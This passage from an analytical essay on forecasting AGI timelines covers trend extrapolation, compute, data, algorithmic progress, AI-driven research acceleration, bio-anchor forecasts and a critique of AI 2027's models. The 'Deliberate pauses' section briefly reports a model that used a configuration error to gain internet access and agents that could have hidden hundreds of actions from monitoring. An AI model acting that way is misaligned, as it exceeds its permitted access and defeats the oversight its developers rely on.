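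If someone applied the rule every year to a trend that lasted 30 years, the median forecast would be too short for the first 15 years and too long for the last 15, which is how a median should behave. Critics are right that the rule always fails at the end of a trend, when it implies that the trend is only half over, but this objection isn't decisive. A more serious problem is that people don't look at trends at random moments. They pay attention when growth has become spectacular, which may be late in the trend. The rule also gives the same forecast for a trend that is about to hit a limit as for one of the same age that isn't. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it isn't evidence that AI progress will continue.

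### Testing extrapolation on 53 technologies

To find out how often extrapolation works, someone has to choose a forecasting method, apply it to many trends and measure the errors, because hand-picked examples can't show this. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did so with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, chemicals and beer.

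Their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock. A shock's effect is permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended. Fitting a straight line through all the points would instead treat a bad year as a temporary departure from the line.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the average change over the previous m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will occur, and because they are independent in the basic model, their variances add up to τK², where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m changes. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, this source adds τ²K²/m.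 Together:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a trend with seven years of data, about the length of METR's. It omits a further correction for estimating K, which matters when m is small.

| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks (τ) | From the wrong drift (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
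| 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | 42 | 6.5 |
| 21 | 21 | 63 | 84 | 9.2 |

When a forecast reaches as far into the future as the data reach into the past (τ = m), the two sources of error contribute equally to the variance. The variance is then twice what it would be if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, and the typical error is about 41% larger. Further out, error in the drift gradually comes to dominate, so the forecast depends mostly on having measured the slope correctly.

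Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each up to 20 years ahead and based only on the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and applying the same correction for this to every technology brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones.

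The forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly changes in cost, with an average fall of about 10% a year. It estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for runs of good and bad years, the same calculation gives just over 1%. Both estimates use the same trendline, but the larger one also reflects how far such trendlines have been off in the past.

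Farmer and Lafond used no information about why any cost was falling, but they could still predict how large their errors would be. This is a good answer to the claim that extrapolation without a causal explanation isn't empirical. A more explanatory model doesn't necessarily do much better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested a model in which costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, measured by total production. The model was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

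### How far the result carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Their backtest therefore shows how far successful technologies stray from their trends, but it probably understates the risk that a promising trend fails to continue.

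It also covers costs, which have fairly stable units. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Their example is solar power, which they calculated could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued, but which still supplies far less. Alexander uses solar power as an example of forecasters expecting a plateau too early, but it is also an example of someone extending an exponential too far. Time horizons may be harder to extrapolate than costs because they measure performance, and an hour of human work doesn't represent the same difficulty everywhere on METR's scale.

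Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Among the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If this also held for METR's long-run trend, which grows faster than any of them improved, a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 5 two years ahead and about 40 seven years ahead. These errors are equivalent to roughly 15 months and three years of growth on that trend. METR's measurements have stayed closer to the trend line than these errors imply, so the estimate may be too pessimistic, but much narrower error margins would need a justification.

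Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the longest span they could test well. This favours METR's trend since 2019 over its trend since 2024, unless there is separate evidence that the rate has really changed. Epoch's comparison provides some such evidence. A forecaster could reasonably give weight to both rates, but using only the faster rate since 2024 means estimating the slope from about two years of data. If yearly shocks are the same size, the typical error seven years ahead is 50% larger than with seven years of data.

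Extrapolation is therefore a tested method when a forecast uses the same quantity and units as the trend, doesn't reach much further than the data, and has margins of error based on past forecast errors. A forecast of METR's horizon one or two years ahead nearly meets these conditions, although the best tests of extrapolation are on other technologies and METR needs longer tasks to check the result. A ten-year forecast is mostly a guess about the slope and shape of the curve. A forecast of AGI also has to assume what horizon AGI would require, which can't be learned from backtesting the trend.

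Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level, and his critics put it on anyone who extends the trend. The burden should depend on how far ahead the forecast goes. For the next year or two, the better default is that the trend continues, and someone who expects a plateau should name the limit that will cause it and say when that limit will take effect. Over a decade or more, neither continuation nor a plateau should be the default, and both sides need evidence about what drives the trend.

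## What drives the trend, and what could slow or stop it?

AI systems have become more capable because developers have spent more on computing power, trained on more data and found better methods. Researchers can measure how fast most of these inputs are growing, and can sometimes estimate when an input will run short.

### Computing power and money

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated 5 November 2026). Aschenbrenner assumed slower growth of half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year.

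| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute. This is only a rough check because the figures cover different periods. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three-quarters of the growth in compute seems to come from spending and a quarter from better chips. If spending stopped growing, developers would need four years to get the increase in compute that they now get in one.

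Spending can't grow this fast for long. At 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost $150 billion in 2030 and $23 trillion in 2034, about a fifth of today's world economy. How far developers get depends on whether customers will pay. OpenAI argues that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* tested this against METR's time horizons. If an AI's work is worth what a person would earn for it, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, which isn't enough if it costs more than twice as much. The commenter thought this was too simple, and it probably is, since someone who can finish a month-long project is usually worth more than someone who can only do an hour of work at a time.

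The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. If chip sales and the largest runs kept growing at their current rates for four years, the largest run would need 16 times its current share of the chips on sale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher estimate for chip growth, 3.3-fold a year, but the share would still have to grow fivefold.

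Companies have some room to increase the compute they use for final training runs. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for these runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. But developers need those experiments to find better algorithms, so moving compute to training would slow algorithmic progress.

Developers have also been making training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the longest runs could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036, and considers much longer runs unlikely. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by building larger chip clusters faster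 or by spreading a run over several clusters, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

Large data centres take about two years to build, so we already have a rough idea of what will exist in 2028. The largest now draw nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest known site would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. The computing power used for a single training run could grow faster, because several sites can work on one run and companies may have plans they haven't announced.

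Epoch AI concludes that these trends appear set to continue through 2030. Its figures support continued rapid growth, but chip sales and construction plans suggest that compute is more likely to grow two- or threefold a year than fivefold. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would need a year and nine months to get the increase they have been getting in one year. Anyone whose forecast assumes fivefold growth until 2030 therefore needs to explain where the additional chips will come from.

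### Data

By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a developer who trains with five times the compute should use about 2.2 times the data. If compute grew fivefold every year, developers would need 25 times as much data after four years, and people don't write that much new text.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* in late 2024 that models of GPT-4's generation had already used most of the readily available data. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, previously one of the most prominent advocates of scaling, said that the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and colleagues thought it was too early to say so, because nobody knew whether developers had tried other sources of data, such as YouTube videos. They added that Sutskever had a reason to play down scaling, because he now ran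 a start-up with much less money for compute than its rivals.

When the usual way of using compute became harder, developers found another, and progress didn't slow down. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

Part of the solution is synthetic data, which AI models generate. In mathematics or programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, a program can pick out the correct attempts, and the developer can train the next model on them. People disagree about how far this can go, and it probably depends on how well the results can be checked. Narayanan and colleagues studied models that keep trying until a checker accepts an answer. In many realistic coding tasks, a slightly unreliable checker was enough to make performance peak after about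 ten attempts and then decline. They studied how models answer questions, not how they are trained, but an unreliable checker would also let wrong answers into a training set.

Many kinds of work have neither much data nor a good way to check results. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, gives the examples of private psychotherapy sessions, confidential business deals, and factory equipment that hardly anyone has filmed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data may not become a bottleneck. They also note that economic growth from AI would produce more data.

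I would expect a shortage of data to make progress more uneven, but not to stop it.

Models would keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming, and more slowly at work that is hard to record or check. This matters for forecasts of AGI, which has to be able to do most kinds of work.

### Better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly saving in compute from better methods. The last column of the table shows the total saving each estimate would imply over four years.

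| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Pretraining, from a 2024 study | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| All stages of development, from a 2025 study | 3.5-fold | 150-fold |
| All stages of development, from a 2026 study | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |

The estimates differ partly in what they include. Those for pretraining leave out reinforcement learning and other improvements made after pretraining, which have contributed a lot since 2024. The estimates also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues, whose study is the source of the first two rows, found that better methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. If they are right, some of what people call algorithmic progress happens only because developers also scale up, and it would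 slow if compute growth slowed.

The remaining problem is missing data. To calculate how much compute a new method saves, researchers need to know how much was used to train each model, and these estimates have been uncertain for models released since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses prices instead. By this measure, the compute open models needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But this is the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, and the estimate comes from a few models over a short period.

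Over four years, algorithmic progress would add less than one order of magnitude to effective compute if the gain is 1.5-fold a year, but four orders of magnitude if it is tenfold a year. By comparison, fivefold annual growth in training compute would add 2.8. Any forecast based on effective compute includes this uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His main reason is that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared OpenAI's benchmark results for different amounts of compute. Giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer a question typically improved its results as much as using 10,000 times as much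 compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers could make such increases at first because they had been using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

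The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute together only double total training compute, but the third makes the total more than five times as large. In early 2026, Ord thought that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. They would then have to rely more on longer answers, which make every use of the model more expensive.

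Ord suggests that scaling might matter about half as much as it used to, but he doesn't predict that progress will stop, and he allows that someone may find something new to scale. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising in 2026, partly because developers can spend more on each attempt and METR's graph doesn't show the cost.

Epoch and Ord could both be right, because Epoch forecasts how much compute developers will have and Ord forecasts how much they will gain from it. His forecast is for 2027 and later, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute it. But his argument is about compute and applies less to progress from better methods.

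### Will AGI need something new?

Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI at any scale. The evidence people cite most often is a survey in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, describes the question as whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, and 76% of respondents thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to The Decoder, 67% of the 475 respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America.

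The question covers all current approaches, not just language models, so the result shows broader doubt than many people realise. But the question doesn't mention a date, so a respondent could think that scaling is very unlikely to be enough and still expect AGI by 2035 because someone will find a better method. Many researchers may well hold both views. In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, which had different respondents, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2042.

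The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were a few months old when the AAAI published its report in March 2025. Some respondents may have counted them as more scaling and others as a new method.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AGI will also need ideas from outside deep learning. In a talk reported by R&D World, Marcus said that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are observations that can stop being true, and that scaling was already fading. His examples were Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people. But GPT-5's time horizon was close to METR's trend, and later models have done much better.

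A more specific argument is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* illustrates this with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first learned from records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even someone who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The author argues that a system that learns this slowly can't keep up with real jobs, which keep changing, and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

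The comparison is less damaging than it looks. A developer has to train a model only once and can then run many copies of it, so slow learning may be acceptable. Language models can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which AlphaStar could not do. The author's confidence also rests partly on the claim that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since described a model that took 12 hours to solve a problem a physicist had been working on for some time. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, this is a counterexample to the author's claim.

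The ARC-AGI tests are a better check on the argument because they are designed to measure how well a system learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software.

These scores are strong evidence that AI systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. They are weaker evidence for scaling, because they don't show how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from new training methods or practice on similar games. Working out the rules of a small game is also much easier than learning a job over several months and remembering it. The sceptics' argument about learning on the job could therefore still be right, but they can no longer cite near-zero scores on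 this test to support it.

### How long would a breakthrough take?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new method. He applies Lindy's law, which he also used to estimate how long the current trend will last. The transformer is nine years old, so his median forecast is that the next advance of that size will come in nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so by the same law an advance as large as that has a 25% chance of coming within about five years.

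He expects developers to adopt a new method quickly because they already have the compute to scale it up. The number of AI researchers is also growing fast, and he thinks this will make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Alexander is right that "AGI needs a breakthrough" doesn't imply "AGI is far off". His use of Lindy's law is weaker, because the rule considers only how long ago the last advance was, not whether anyone has a promising idea for the next one. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a median wait of nine years. The next advance on his list took another 34 years. The rule gives a wait that long about a one-in-five chance, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does show that the median is a poor guide to when the next advance will come.

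The next breakthrough would also have to be the one AGI needs. If there is a one-in-three chance of that, Alexander's 25% chance within three years falls to about 8%. He thinks progress will most likely resume where language models leave off and continue at the same rate, but his only evidence is past cases in which new methods allowed scaling to continue.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A line fitted to past data also misses changes in how developers do research. If AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms lead to better AI, progress could speed up without any more compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, it happens if:

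(direct effect of efficiency on research) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1

Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the total is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency lets researchers add to efficiency more than 1% faster, so growth speeds up. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless the developer adds people or compute. The first term is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

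Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came out. The index gains 14 points a year, so 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold annual increase in productivity, and 15% to a sevenfold one. The feedback was therefore still below the threshold, though it had been getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't rule out that AI will reach the threshold soon.

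Their model also shows how an acceleration could end early. Researchers might run out of compute for experiments, or AI might help with everything except judging which ideas are worth trying. If the software that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Algorithmic progress could also speed up without most of the economy speeding up, which would matter a great deal to a forecast of AGI.

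In Tadepalli's model, sustaining an acceleration requires fast enough progress in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does with a given amount of compute. Progress on the first looks fast enough, but the second is borderline. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2, and the margin of error is wide. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. That figure depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. An acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

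The newest evidence is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own version of Epoch's index (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump with Claude Mythos. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of it, according to a summary by Globaia.

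The same summary reports, however, that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models in the earlier trend. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has partly been catching up. METR also found that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could help other developers go faster.

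Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the study. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Testing ideas takes both compute and labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times, but this agreement is weak evidence because the model is rough and the polls are informal.

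Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but METR's result doesn't establish that it will. Anthropic's compute and staff are still growing, so AI can double the pace of progress even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on quantities that Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli find very uncertain. The acceleration is a reason for someone extending METR's or Epoch's trend to widen the forecast towards earlier dates, but not to assume that the pace of progress will keep doubling.

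### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

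A pause this short barely affects a forecast. It delays one company by a few weeks while its competitors continue, and the company may recover some of the lost time later. To delay AGI by years, a pause would have to last much longer and include all the leading developers.

In September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. METR was still investigating Anthropic when Amodei made the call, and it found no sign that the company's own progress had slowed.

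We can't estimate how likely a long pause is from past trends, because the data since 2019 don't include one. Pauses may also become more likely as models become more capable, because they can cause more serious incidents. In October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw in the company's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

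## How is a trend turned into a date for AGI?

The last step in the argument is that measured abilities will reach the level of AGI by a certain date. A forecaster can extend a trend to predict how high it will be in 2028 or 2030. To get a date for AGI, the forecaster also needs a threshold, the level on the same scale that counts as AGI. No scaling study has measured this threshold, so forecasters have to guess it.

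### A date from METR's time horizon

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. Suppose that the horizon was exactly 16 hours, that it keeps doubling at a constant rate, and that AGI arrives when it reaches the threshold. Then:

date = March 2026 + doubling time × log₂(threshold / 16 hours)

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the starting length. For example, a month of work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings. The table uses METR's doubling times for models released since 2024 (89 days) and since 2019 (196 days).

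| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 89 days | Date if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | April 2028 | October 2030 |

The highest threshold is 36 times the lowest, but it delays the date by only 15 months at the faster rate and by less than three years at the slower one. This is an advantage of the method, because if growth stays exponential, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the threshold and still get a date only a few years off.

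The date also depends on the required success rate. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 3.4 doublings, which take 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

We can use the same arithmetic to work out a threshold that a forecaster hasn't stated. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* suggests a median of three years until AGI, based on METR's recent trend. If Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours grew tenfold a year, it would reach 5,300 hours in three years. The forecast is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming that AGI needs a horizon of 5,300 hours, or a little over two and a half work-years.

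### A threshold based on the brain

Before METR measured any time horizons, Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation with effective compute. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer will be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck so she could forecast a measurable quantity instead of intelligence itself.

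Nobody knew how much compute TAI would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. For several of these "anchors", she started from the amount of computation the human brain does and estimated how much it would take to train a model of similar power. That depends on how long the model has to act to produce one useful piece of training data, and she considered lengths from seconds to years. Another anchor was the computation done by the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

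The report's median date for transformative AI (TAI) was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarised the result as a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance of TAI by 2036.

Earlier forecasts that used the brain as a threshold gave very different dates. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes several of them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil predicted it by 2029. The brain is an intuitive comparison, but it evidently leaves a lot of room for judgment.

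### Which of Cotra's inputs held up

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's forecast using a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast developers' spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper. She made a smaller mistake by ignoring that training runs were getting longer. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would add about 30% to effective compute each year, when Epoch's figure was about 200%.

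| Growth per year | Earlier assumption | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between the two forecasts of effective compute.

The assumed growth rate can move a forecast by ten years. Suppose TAI needed 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, reaching that level would take almost 22 years, until about 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it would take until about 2032. Cotra's median was later than either date because her calculation was more complicated.

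Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, fell 44-fold. It halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain per year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist. Later research found that algorithms had improved faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, which suggested raising the rate instead.

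She acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later said that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

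The correction is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true rate were 1.5-fold, Cotra's assumption would have been only slightly too low.

Astral Codex Ten also judges Cotra's date against other forecasts. It treats the 2050s as implausible and says that a rerun with Epoch's numbers gives 2030, which "matches the current vibes". Neither date has been tested, because nobody has built AGI yet. The data since 2020 can show that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, but not whether her threshold was right.

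Astral Codex Ten partly defends the threshold by pointing out that the strange anchors, some very high and others very low, roughly cancel out, so using only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The brain may still be a poor guide to how much compute an AI needs. If the threshold is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the date is wrong by about three years at Epoch's growth rate and more than five at the rate Cotra assumed.

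Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. That use is more reasonable, but the limits depend on the same growth rates as the median date.

### Davidson's revision

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's contribution to AI research. He kept her way of setting the threshold, but divided research and development into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them.

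Astral Codex Ten says better growth estimates moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's model with his own settings, and Crox's rerun of that model with Epoch's numbers gave 2030. Better growth estimates therefore brought the date forward by at least ten years, although nobody had learned anything new about how much compute AGI needs.

### AI 2027 and the superhuman coder

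Forecasters have since moved from comparisons with the brain to benchmarks. The most influential example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods. In one, they extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon to a chosen threshold. In the other, they predicted when AIs would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then added time for the abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

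*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examined the code. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, had set the horizon for a superhuman coder at ten years, and his colleague Nikola at a month and a half. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the shape of the curve mattered even more to the forecast.

The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, n doublings take:

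4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach different thresholds, before the model's other adjustments.

| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 45 months | 29 months |
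| 10 work-years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion work-years | 238 months | 45 months |

With the accelerating curve, raising the threshold for AGI from a ten-year horizon to a trillion-year horizon delays the date by only eight months. The date depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each took 5% less, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months instead of 45. Yet the original simulations used 10% in every run, with no allowance for uncertainty. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

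The AI Futures Project expects acceleration for a theoretical reason. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. But this argument depends on AI getting that far, and it provides no estimate of when the curve will steepen or how quickly.

The forecasters also argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this is true of language models, because they have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. No one has tested either claim on tasks that long.

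*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers criticism of the forecasters' model and how they presented it. They still considered it the least bad timelines model available, and they wanted to publish their reasoning so that others could criticise it. Lifland had already agreed to remove one of their arguments for acceleration. Publishing the model made its faults easier to find, but being the best model available doesn't make it reliable enough to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive.

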